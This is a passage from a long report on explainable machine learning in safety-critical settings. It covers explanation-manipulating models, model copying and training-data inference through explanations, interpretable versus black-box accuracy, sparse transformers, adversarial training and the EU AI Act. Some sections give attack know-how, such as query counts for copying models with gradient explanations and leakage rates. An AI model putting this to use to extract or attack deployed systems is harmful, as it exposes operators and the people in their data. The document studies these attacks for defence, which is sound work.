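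Another method averages over noisy copies of the input and guarantees, with high probability, that a minimum number of the top-ranked features stay at the top. EnsembleSHAP's guarantee for voting classifiers is more useful for security because it concerns the features an attacker has altered.

All of these certificates depend on the model and the explanation software being genuine, so they offer no protection against a supplier who has manipulated either. When Noppel and Wressnegger surveyed the field, they found no in-depth work on detecting models manipulated to mislead explanation methods. They expect existing methods for detecting backdoors to help, but nobody had yet tested this thoroughly.

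A buyer can still make such manipulation harder. The simplest step is to obtain the model and compute the explanations with independent software. Comparing several explanation methods also helps, because an attack on one method usually does not work on methods from a different family unless the attacker designed it to. But Bhusal and colleagues found that explanation methods disagree widely even without manipulation, so disagreement alone is weak evidence of an attack.

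A more specialised defence, tangent space projection, keeps only the part of an explanation that corresponds to realistic variation in the data. Since the defender estimates this variation from the data, a manipulated model has less influence on the resulting explanation. This requires trustworthy data, which the buyer of a finished model may not have.

### What an explanation gives away

An honest explanation can also help an attacker, because it contains information that the output alone does not. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of this problem. In 13 the aim was to copy the model, in nine to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, and in four to reconstruct someone's private input. One study had two of these aims.

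Copying a model is partly a commercial problem, but it also affects safety because an attacker can practise on the copy without the operator noticing. How much an explanation helps an attacker copy the model depends on the type of explanation. A gradient explanation of a linear model is the list of its weights, and for more complicated models it still saves the attacker a great deal of work.

| Attacker's aim | With explanations | Without explanations |
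|---|---|---|
| Copy a digit classifier to 95% accuracy | 10 queries | 1,000 queries |
| Copy a CIFAR-10 photograph classifier to 81% accuracy | 2.5 million queries | 20 million queries |
| Tell whether a brain-wave recording was in the training data | 77% correct | 58% correct |

The first two results involve gradients and the last involves counterfactuals. Even the smaller figure for the photograph classifier is large enough that an operator should notice the traffic.

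Oksuz and colleagues argue that the right measure is the difference the explanation makes to an otherwise identical attacker:

$$\Delta=M(\text{output and explanation})-M(\text{output alone})$$

where $M$ is the attacker's success, with the same background knowledge and the same number of queries in both cases. For the brain-wave recordings, $\Delta$ is 19 percentage points. In a study that trained copies on four image collections with and without explanations, the largest gains were 1.25 and 1.53 points on the two easiest collections, and 9.25 and 7.45 on the two harder ones.

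Many studies do not compare an attack that uses explanations with the same attack without them. One attack on training data reached an AUROC of 0.915 to 0.931 using explanations, but a version without them also performed much better than older attacks, so part of the success came from the improved procedure.

If a hospital trained its model only on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis. The risk varies considerably. An attack that used counterfactuals for loan applicants identified 5.13 per cent of the training records while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the other records. With several other combinations of data and method, the attack did barely better than chance.

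Explanations can also expose people whose data the developer never used for training. A patient's Shapley values depend on that patient's own measurements. For linear regression, exact Shapley values can be enough to recover those measurements without error, but for other models the recovery is only approximate. In a related study, explanations revealed attributes such as race or sex even when the developer had removed them from the model's inputs, because other features correlated with them.

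The detail that makes an explanation useful often helps an attacker too. Several different counterfactuals give a user more choice, but they also reveal more of the boundary between two classes to someone trying to copy the model. A surrogate of the whole model, like the decision trees that Trustee extracts, is convenient for auditors, but nobody can withdraw it once it is public, and one study found that a published surrogate can leak more about the training data than the original model does.

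### Explanations in a power grid

*Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026) examines this conflict in critical infrastructure. The dissertation covers models that detect substation intrusions, classify power supply disturbances and monitor industrial equipment by camera. It concludes that explanations systematically reduce an attacker's uncertainty, and that attacks guided by them achieve more with fewer changes. The difficulty of translating this knowledge into physically plausible grid traffic limited the advantage.

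Sánchez Collado also concludes that explanations speed up the copying of models, but the experiment on an intrusion detector does not show this, because the attacker copied the model first and then computed explanations from the copy. An attacker who can build a good copy can compute explanations from it, so the operator gains little by withholding the original model's explanations.

### Access, limits and noise

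Oksuz and colleagues distinguish several ways explanations can reach an attacker, and no single remedy covers them all. The system may return explanations to anyone who asks, the attacker may compute them from ordinary outputs, or someone may steal a report written for another person. Insiders may have direct access, and developers may publish a surrogate model.

Role-based access limits people to the explanations they need for their work. A control-room operator may need to know which three sensors caused an alarm, but rarely needs exact gradients. An inspector may need them, and can examine them on the company's premises. Encryption, short retention periods and access logs make it harder to steal stored reports. Reviews recommend these standard measures, but Oksuz and colleagues cite no experiment that measured how much they reduce the leakage. The measures also don't prevent an attacker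 from computing explanations from the model's outputs. Restricting access deprives outsiders, such as patients and independent researchers, of a means of checking the system, and a company can cite trade secrets as a further reason for refusing them.

Query limits work against attackers who need many queries. With a limit of 100 a day, copying the digit classifier from its labels would take ten days, but with gradient explanations it would take only ten queries, so the limit would not slow the attacker. Query limits therefore protect less as explanations become more informative. An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts. Strict limits may obstruct engineers who need thousands of explanations to search a dataset for shortcuts.

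Adding noise to explanations is the defence with the best experimental support, but its results are also the most uneven. One study tested clipping, masking and noise on 15 explanation methods. These measures reduced leakage about the training data by 46.5 to 95 per cent, while the explanations lost at most 3.3 per cent of their usefulness on average. In another study, a simple change to the explanations altered the accuracy of a copied model by less than one percentage point. Noise can therefore hide who was in the training data and still leave enough structure for an attacker to copy the model. It also protects less if an attacker can combine many noisy answers.

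Operators have to protect both a model's outputs and its explanations. In one test, a defence disguised the model's confidence scores but did not change the explanation heatmaps, and an attack that used explanations still had an AUROC of 0.872 to 0.885.

Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee instead. The developer adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result:

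$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]$$

Here $M$ is the training procedure, $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one record, and $S$ is any set of possible results. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, including a patient's record can make any result at most 10.5 per cent more likely. Explanations computed only from the finished model have the same guarantee. The guarantee does not cover a new patient whose case the model explains later, and it does not prevent anyone from copying the model. In practice, training this way can also substantially reduce the model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations, which is a serious drawback where a wrong output can injure someone.

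Sánchez Collado tested a different approach, moving target defence, which keeps changing part of the system so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. The defence randomised the device address in substation messages, a field that an intrusion detector had relied on heavily. The detector then gave more weight to the length and content of the messages, and its accuracy fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. Another type of detector, which learns normal traffic without labelled attacks, fell from 87 to 47 per cent. According to the dissertation's abstract, the defence can significantly improve robustness. However, against inputs designed to evade detection, the first detector's accuracy was 13 per cent and a simpler linear detector's was zero.

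## Does an explainable model perform worse?

Differential privacy and moving target defence both made models less accurate, and many engineers expect explainability to do the same. A post-hoc explanation cannot lower accuracy because it leaves the model unchanged, but it takes time to compute. An inherently interpretable model has to be simple enough to read, which may make it less accurate, but explaining its output takes almost no extra time. Either choice can also affect how well the model resists attack.

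Comparisons that mix the two approaches can mislead. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that studies with some form of explainability scored slightly higher than the rest, 0.916 against 0.891, on a measure of how well the predicted tumour overlaps the real one. The difference was far from statistically significant. Most of these studies had added heatmaps to finished networks, which could not change the score.

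### Many equally accurate models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The argument is mainly about tabular data in which each column has a clear meaning, such as a patient's age or a cable's year of installation. On such data, Rudin sees little difference in performance between neural networks and much simpler models once the columns are well prepared.

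The technical reason concerns what researchers call the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

$$R=\{f\in\mathcal F:\;L(f)\le L_{\text{best}}+\theta\}$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the family of models under consideration, $L$ is a model's error and $\theta$ is the difference in error the developer is willing to ignore. Finite data rarely identify a single best model. On 1,000 test cases, for example, a measured accuracy of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. Rudin argues that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read.

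*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a minimum number of simple models in the Rashomon set, assuming that every complex model has a simple one within some small distance $\delta$. Under this assumption, every ball of radius $\delta$ that fits inside the set contains a simple model. If 50 such balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least 50 simple models.

The argument depends mostly on this assumption. It is plausible for a table with 20 meaningful columns but much less plausible for photographs, where a short list of rules about individual pixels will perform far worse than a good network.

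Even where a simple model exists, someone has to find it. Rudin formulates the search as

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\Bigl(\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)\Bigr)$$

where size might be the number of rules. With $\lambda=0.01$, the model gains another rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list of rules would take far too long, but an algorithm called CORELS can rule out most of them mathematically. It found the best list for a dataset on reoffending in Florida in under a minute.

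The three rules in that list use only age, sex and the number of previous offences. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that needs more than 130 pieces of information. More inputs also leave more room for mistakes. If each entry has a 1 per cent chance of a typing error, 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries. An attacker who can tamper with records also has fewer entries to change on the shorter form, though each one matters more.

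Rudin's work on New York's power grid is closer to a safety-critical application. The task was to predict failures from repair notes, inspection reports and cable records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Much larger gains came from reading the models to find errors and false assumptions in the data, then correcting them. In the end, the most accurate models were simple. This supports Rudin's claim that interpretability can improve accuracy, but it is one project by a specialist in interpretable models.

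### Tests on many datasets

A broader test comes from Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*. They compared seven common machine-learning models with seven generalised additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature:

$$\text{score}(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

A person can read such a model as a series of graphs, one for each feature. The curves can have any shape, so the model can learn that both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous, which a straight line cannot represent.

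Kruschel and colleagues compared models on 20 tabular datasets in 68,500 runs, about 245 for each combination of model and dataset. The number of runs matters because comparing a carefully tuned network with a carelessly tuned simple model would not show which type is more accurate. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. A black box may still be more accurate on a particular dataset, so a developer has to measure the difference on that dataset.

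It is also hard to know in advance which readable model to choose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a number, the ranking was fairly consistent, and the best methods were explainable boosting machines, which are additive models, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. When the task was to choose between two classes, no ranking held across datasets, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict the best method. Most of the decisions in this report, such as whether network traffic is an attack, are choices between two classes. A fair test of interpretability must therefore include several readable models, since one poor result may only mean that the developer chose the wrong one.

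### The pneumonia model

The pneumonia model Lipton describes, which learned that asthma lowered the risk of death, came from a mid-1990s project. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* how the fault was found and what the project gave up to avoid it.

The project was meant to help hospitals decide which patients to admit and which to treat at home. AUROC here measures how well a model ranks patients who died above those who survived. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.77.

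The project still chose logistic regression. Another model, made of readable rules, had learned from the same data that asthma lowered the risk, and the researchers assumed that the network had learned this too. They knew several ways to correct the network for asthma, but they worried that it had learned other things they could not see. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a possible example. If doctors treated pregnant women more aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia and recommended sending them home.

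Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data from the project with additive models extended to include functions of two features. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. They also used data on hundreds of thousands of patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUROC for both tasks.

| Model | Readable | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
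|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models performed at least as well as the two black boxes on pneumonia and almost identically to the better one on the second task. The performance that the earlier project gave up for readability was largely lost by using logistic regression. However, the table does not include a modern neural network.

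The pneumonia model with pairs consisted of 56 graphs, 46 for single features and ten for pairs of features. The graph for asthma showed the same dangerous pattern as before, and a developer could remove it without retraining the rest of the model. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since patients with these conditions may receive earlier and more intensive care.

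The heart-rate graph showed a different fault. The data recorded a rate of zero for 91 per cent of patients, because whoever compiled them had entered zero when the rate was unmeasured or presumed normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital later entered real measurements, a healthy rate of 80 would fall in a range where the model had no data. Testing the model on cases from the same records would not have revealed the problem.

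Judging a model by its test score can even discourage developers from correcting it. Patients with asthma in the test data had also received intensive care, so deleting the asthma graph would probably lower the model's measured accuracy slightly while making it safer to use for admissions.

Even with a readable graph, a reviewer has to know how doctors treat asthma to recognise the pattern as dangerous. With thousands of features, as in the second task, a reviewer may also never reach the graph that shows a dangerous pattern.

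### Images and language

For images, developers can build some of the explanation into the network. A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that people have named, then bases its answer only on those. A road-sign classifier might estimate whether a sign is octagonal, red and has white lettering before it answers "stop sign". If a sticker changed the answer, an inspector could see which concept had changed. But the part that recognises the concepts is still an ordinary network, so an attacker can target it.

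Rudin describes a similar design, in which the network compares parts of a picture with typical parts of training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of that species in the training images. The network calculates its classification from these comparisons. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from, though harder to train.

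*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of language models, concludes that concept bottleneck models and similar explainable designs typically perform worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks.

OpenAI has tried to make language models readable at a lower level. In an ordinary network, each neuron is connected to many others and often responds to several unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

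The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a quotation with a single or double mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and connections, that could still do it. A circuit was sufficient if the model still performed the task when they froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. Freezing the circuit and leaving everything else running severely damaged performance, which showed that the circuit was also necessary.

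Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of the same overall ability. The circuit for quotation marks needed only nine connections. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another detected its type, and a later part of the model copied the type to the end of the text. Understanding one such circuit took a researcher about a day.

Another circuit showed why this might matter for security. The model calculated how deeply a list was nested by averaging over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would cause errors. Long lists did cause errors, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had used the explanation to find a weakness before anyone had seen an error, which few of the attribution studies achieved.

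Gao and colleagues measure lost ability by the pretraining loss, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. For a model of fixed total size, more zero weights mean simpler circuits and a higher loss. Making the whole model larger improves both, so developers can recover some of the lost ability by using more computation. The lost ability is therefore hard to express as a single percentage, because it depends on how much computation the developer uses.

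Sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. By comparison, Beam, the model that Alfano and colleagues monitored with a probe, has roughly 500 billion parameters.

Two papers from 2026 improve on parts of this. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* finds that a substantial share of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* uses a different design, in which a fixed mathematical rule replaces the large learned dictionaries that had made such models use too much memory. It reports a "modest interpretability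 tax" at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. This is good progress, but an operator who needs a current model's abilities cannot yet buy one that is interpretable by design. Gao and colleagues are also trying to connect sparse models to existing ones, so that the sparse model can serve as a readable stand-in, but their results are preliminary.

### Computing time

Explanations that come from a separate calculation may arrive too late. For 20 features, exact Shapley values need $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ model runs, which take about 17 minutes at a millisecond each. Hardware that processes 1,000 inputs at once might reduce this to a second, but a camera that takes ten pictures a second leaves 0.1 seconds for each picture.

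The usual remedy is to sample. Instead of averaging a feature's contribution over every possible order, the software averages over a few random ones. The scores with no features and with all 20 are the same for every order, so each order takes only 19 additional runs. The error shrinks slowly:

$$\text{typical error}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}$$

where $m$ is the number of orders and $\sigma$ measures how much the contribution varies between them. The table assumes that $\sigma$ is 0.2, that each run takes a millisecond and that the model handles one input at a time.

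| Explanation | Model runs | Time | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes | 0 |
| 400 random orders | 7,602 | 7.6 seconds | 0.01 |
| 5 random orders | 97 | 0.1 seconds | 0.09 |
| Terms of an additive model | 1 | 0.001 seconds | 0 |

Only the last two rows meet the camera's deadline. An error of 0.09 is acceptable if a sticker's true share is 0.75, but not if the operator needs to distinguish 0.15 from 0.05. SHAP may need more computation than the table shows, because it usually simulates a missing feature by substituting values from other examples. With 100 such examples, every figure in the second column except the last is 100 times larger.

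A simple gradient needs about as much computation as three runs of the model and easily meets the deadline, but it measures something different, namely how the output reacts to tiny changes. A probe needs even less computation, as Google found with Gemini, but it detects only what its developers trained it to detect.

The additive model explains every decision without delay because it has to calculate each feature's term to produce its answer. If each term averages zero over the data, these terms are the exact Shapley values of its score.

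The disadvantage of interpretable models arises earlier, during development. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* finds that methods which explicitly search for small models take significantly longer to train. Rudin adds that development also takes time from people who understand both the subject and the method, and many organisations don't have such people. A few more days of training matter little for a model that will control equipment for years, but longer training is a greater burden for intrusion detectors that operators retrain often.

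### Training against attacks

The most direct way to make a model resist adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the developer alters each training example to make the model fail and then trains it on the altered version. Formally, the model minimises its loss $\ell$ under the worst alteration $\delta$ that changes no feature by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ell(w;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr]\;\approx\;\min_w\;\mathbb E\Bigl[\ell(w;\,x,\,y)+\varepsilon\sum_i\Bigl|\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial x_i}\Bigr|\Bigr]$$

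The approximation holds for small alterations. Its last term adds up the loss's sensitivity to each feature, and a simple gradient heatmap displays these same sensitivities. Adversarial training therefore penalises the model for small sensitivities that do not improve predictions enough to justify the risk. The model tends to lose its faint, scattered dependence on many pixels, which makes the heatmap clearer.

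An imaginary sign classifier shows why this lowers accuracy. It distinguishes two types of sign, labelled +1 and −1. The sign's shape is coded as +1 or −1 and matches the label for 95 per cent of signs. There are also 100 faint texture features, each with an average of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Each is barely informative alone, but they vary independently, so their average predicts the label very well. An attacker can change any feature by up to 0.6.

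| The model relies on | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 texture features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100 faint marks |
| The shape | 95% | 95% | One strong mark |

The attacker can shift the average texture from 0.3 to −0.3, which reverses nearly every answer, but cannot turn a shape value of 1 into a negative number. Adversarial training pushes the model towards the second row. The model loses five points of accuracy because it stops using real information that an attacker could easily falsify.

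The clearer heatmap explains a different model. The first model's heatmap, with its 100 faint marks, was already perfectly faithful. A developer who chose the model with the clearer heatmap would get the more robust one here, but guided backpropagation also produces clear heatmaps, and those hardly depend on the model.

A real model loses more accuracy the more it relied on such fragile features. For comparison, DeepProv's repair of a CIFAR-10 classifier lowered its accuracy on harmless images by three percentage points. Adversarial training also takes longer than ordinary training, because the software has to search for a harmful alteration at every step. It protects mainly against the kinds of alterations used in training, so a model that resists faint changes to every pixel may still be vulnerable to a sticker.

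### Are readable models easier to attack?

If a company publishes a short list of rules, an attacker can read it too. Rudin doubts that secrecy helps much, and argues that people can cheat a system only if it is badly designed. A good credit score, for instance, should improve only when the applicant becomes more creditworthy, so publishing its rules does no harm.

This reply works if changing the feature also changes the correct classification, but in security it often doesn't. The sender of malicious traffic can change the timing of packets without making the attack any less harmful, and a sticker can change how a stop sign looks without changing what it means. A readable detector is therefore safe to publish only if it relies on features that the attacker cannot change without giving up the attack.

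A small model does have an advantage for defenders, who can test it more thoroughly than a large network. In experiments with short decision trees, *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) lists every input alteration that makes the best tree fail, which would be impossible for a large network. It then tests these alterations on other trees that are almost as accurate. The more the trees differ from one another, the more likely it is that some of them still give the right answer.

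An operator could therefore keep several equally accurate trees in reserve and switch to another after an attack. But each tree released reveals more information about the training data. An attacker who knows several trees can also try to fool all of them at once, although this takes much more computation and may be impossible if the trees are different enough.

### Is careful testing enough?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that developers should focus less on explanations and more on evidence that a model works. They think current explanation methods are unlikely to help doctors with decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation on the developer's own data and on data from elsewhere, and warn against requiring explainability for clinical use.

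A related argument compares opaque models to medicines. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work because trials have shown that they are effective, and the argument holds that a well-tested opaque model could be used for the same reason. Choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it would then harm patients. If 1,000 people in a screening programme have a disease, a model that detects 93 per cent of cases misses 20 more than one that detects 95 per cent.

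Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Nobody would have to give up accuracy under this rule, so it avoids much of the objection that interpretable models perform worse. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, so they would at least have to try them. The disagreement is therefore sharpest for images and language, where interpretable models do perform worse.

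Rudin also questions how far a validated score can be trusted. In slides published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Rudin lists assumptions people make when they rely on a black box, including that the dataset is trustworthy, that the information was entered correctly and that the reported accuracy applies to the people concerned. The heart rates recorded as zero violated at least one of these assumptions.

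Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that hospitals can demand both validation and explanation rather than choosing between them. Explanations may reveal that a model is clinically implausible before anyone spends money on a trial. Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison of AI models with drugs. A complex model may be more like an X-ray machine, which hospitals let only specialists operate because the operator has to understand how it can fail.

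Cinà and colleagues concede that heatmaps are of limited use for single images, because nobody can tell whether the model is responding to a kidney or something else in the highlighted area. They expect more from explanations of health records, since a doctor can judge whether a high glucose level is a sensible reason for the model's output. Ghassemi's position also allows for this kind of inspection. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of Ghassemi's talks, explanations should be used to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

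This debate is mostly about accidents, and an opponent changes what a validated score means. Validation estimates how often the model $f$ is wrong on inputs $x$ that arise naturally, while an attacker chooses the input:

$$\text{validated error}=P\bigl[f(x)\ne y\bigr],\qquad \text{error under attack}=P\bigl[\text{some }x'\in A(x)\text{ has }f(x')\ne y\bigr]$$

Here $y$ is the right answer and $A(x)$ contains every version of the input that the attacker could produce. If a model makes no mistakes on 100,000 randomly chosen cases, its validated error is below about 3 in 100,000, at 95 per cent confidence, but its error under attack could still be 100 per cent. Testing in more hospitals does not measure error under attack, because their patients are not selected to deceive the model. Testers can add attacks to the validation, but they will only measure the model's error under the attacks they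 thought of.

A readable model can still lose too much accuracy to be worth using. Suppose that ten in a million decisions involve an attack, that a readable model would let the operator stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and that it is one percentage point less accurate. For every million decisions, it prevents at most five attacks and causes about 10,000 additional errors, so it is worth using only if an attack does at least 2,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. An attack that blacks out a city may do that much harm, but one that changes a single diagnosis is very unlikely to. If the readable model is equally accurate, as it often is on tabular data, it prevents attacks without causing additional errors.

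## What does EU law require of high-risk systems?

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, which include many safety-critical applications. These requirements may already settle part of a company's decision about whether an explainable model is worth its cost. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act and postponed most of them.

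Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a surgical robot, that needs an outside assessment under EU safety law. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

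The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives opacity as one reason for the law. Its overview, *AI Act*, says that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether an employer or benefits office has treated someone unfairly. This argument is about fairness and does not mention attackers.

### Transparency and human oversight

*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system's operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity they have tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. A shortcut that an attacker could exploit seems to be such a circumstance, at least once the provider knows about it.

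The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", which suggests that some systems will have no such ability. Article 13 doesn't mention attributions, surrogates, counterfactuals or interpretable models. It requires providers to name the metrics behind their accuracy figures but has no corresponding rule for the faithfulness of an explanation. A provider could therefore supply a heatmap that barely depends on the model, and a deployer would have to object on other grounds, such as the general duty to make the output interpretable.

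*Article 14*, on the same Commission site, deals with human oversight. The provider must deliver the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for a tendency towards over-reliance
- interpret the output correctly
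- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state.

The duty to make anomalies detectable is the closest the article comes to requiring explanation as a security measure, since a successful attack is an anomaly. But the article mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example of what to take into account when interpreting the output. An operator might also detect anomalies without an explanation, by comparing the output with a second sensor.

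*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming automation bias in legislation. Making people aware of the bias is a modest aim, given that general warnings about mental shortcuts often failed to help people in experiments. Article 14 of the Act prescribes a concrete procedure only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even this rule has exceptions for law enforcement and border control, and Article 14 has no equivalent for control rooms or hospitals.

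### Protection against attacks

*Article 15* contains the security requirements. High-risk systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples
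- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws.

The article does not mention explanation. An attribution-based detector could count as a measure to detect adversarial examples, but so could one based on simple image statistics. Leaving the choice of method open is sensible, because explanation-based detectors have not consistently outperformed others.

Article 15's requirement to address confidentiality attacks may conflict with Article 13. Detailed explanations can leak information, so a provider that helps deployers interpret outputs may also make these attacks easier. Neither article sets out how to balance the two duties. The conflict is manageable if only the deployer's staff see the explanations, but more serious if the system shows them to the public.

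*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models. One difficulty is in the wording of Article 15, which requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figure, such as the share of adversarial examples that a system must resist. The article leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

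The main security duty may not cover a provider that planted a backdoor in its own model, because the provider would probably not be an "unauthorised third party". Other duties, such as the one to give deployers correct information, would still apply.

The Omnibus also confirms that a high-risk system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to products with digital elements, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it fulfils the relevant conditions.

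The AI Act connects transparency to security most clearly in Article 13, which requires providers to tell deployers how secure a system is. Providers can meet this requirement without explaining any output. The Act does not state that providers should use explanations to make systems more secure, and the Omnibus lists vulnerability to attacks and lack of transparency as separate risks.

The Act does more to help companies get access to models, which many of the better-supported security checks require. Under the amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its AI model must agree in writing on the necessary information, technical access and other assistance. A company that builds a diagnostic tool on someone else's language model could use this requirement to negotiate the access it needs to run probes. A hospital that buys the finished tool is a deployer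 and has no such right under this provision.

### The right to an explanation

*Article 86* gives individuals a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

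The article requires less than an explanation of the model. A bank might comply by stating that a credit score led to the refusal and that income and missed payments were the main factors. The article does not require a SHAP value for each feature or specify how to check whether the stated factors were the real ones. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

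The right to an explanation does not extend to safety components of critical infrastructure, such as those that control road traffic or electricity supply. This exception probably does little harm to security, because a grid controller rarely makes decisions about a particular person, and a resident who received an explanation after a blackout would be unlikely to recognise poisoned training data. Articles 13 to 15 still cover these systems, so the operator must receive the required information and means of oversight.

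### Systems outside the main rules

Many other safety-critical systems fall outside Articles 13 to 15. Annex I of the Act divides regulated products into two groups. The requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices. Section B covers products that the Act leaves to the laws of each sector, such as aircraft, motor vehicles, trains and ships' equipment. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

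| System | Articles 13 to 15 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Apply | Applies |
| Safety component of an electricity grid | Apply | Does not apply |
| High-risk medical device | Apply, but the Commission may limit them | Applies only if Annex III also lists the use |
| Machinery | Replaced by requirements in machinery law | Does not apply |
| Aircraft or motor vehicle | Left to sector law | Does not apply |

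According to the Omnibus, sector laws for Section B products will "in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. For machinery, the Commission must adopt rules that reflect the Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, the Commission has more room to depart from the requirements, because it need only take them "into account" when it adopts rules on AI safety components.

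The Commission may also limit the requirements for Section A products where existing product law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. A medical device could then be exempt from part of Article 13 or 15, but the exemption must not reduce overall protection.

The new definition of a safety component also affects who has to comply. A component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or quality control do not qualify. However, the Omnibus also includes any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. This largely closes the security gap that a test based only on the provider's intent would leave. For example, software that adjusts a boiler to save fuel is not intended to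 reduce safety risks, but it might cause an explosion if someone manipulates it.

### When the requirements apply

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), six days before the requirements would have begun to apply to stand-alone systems. The reasons stated in the Omnibus for the delay include late technical standards and the late establishment of national authorities to enforce the law.

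| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
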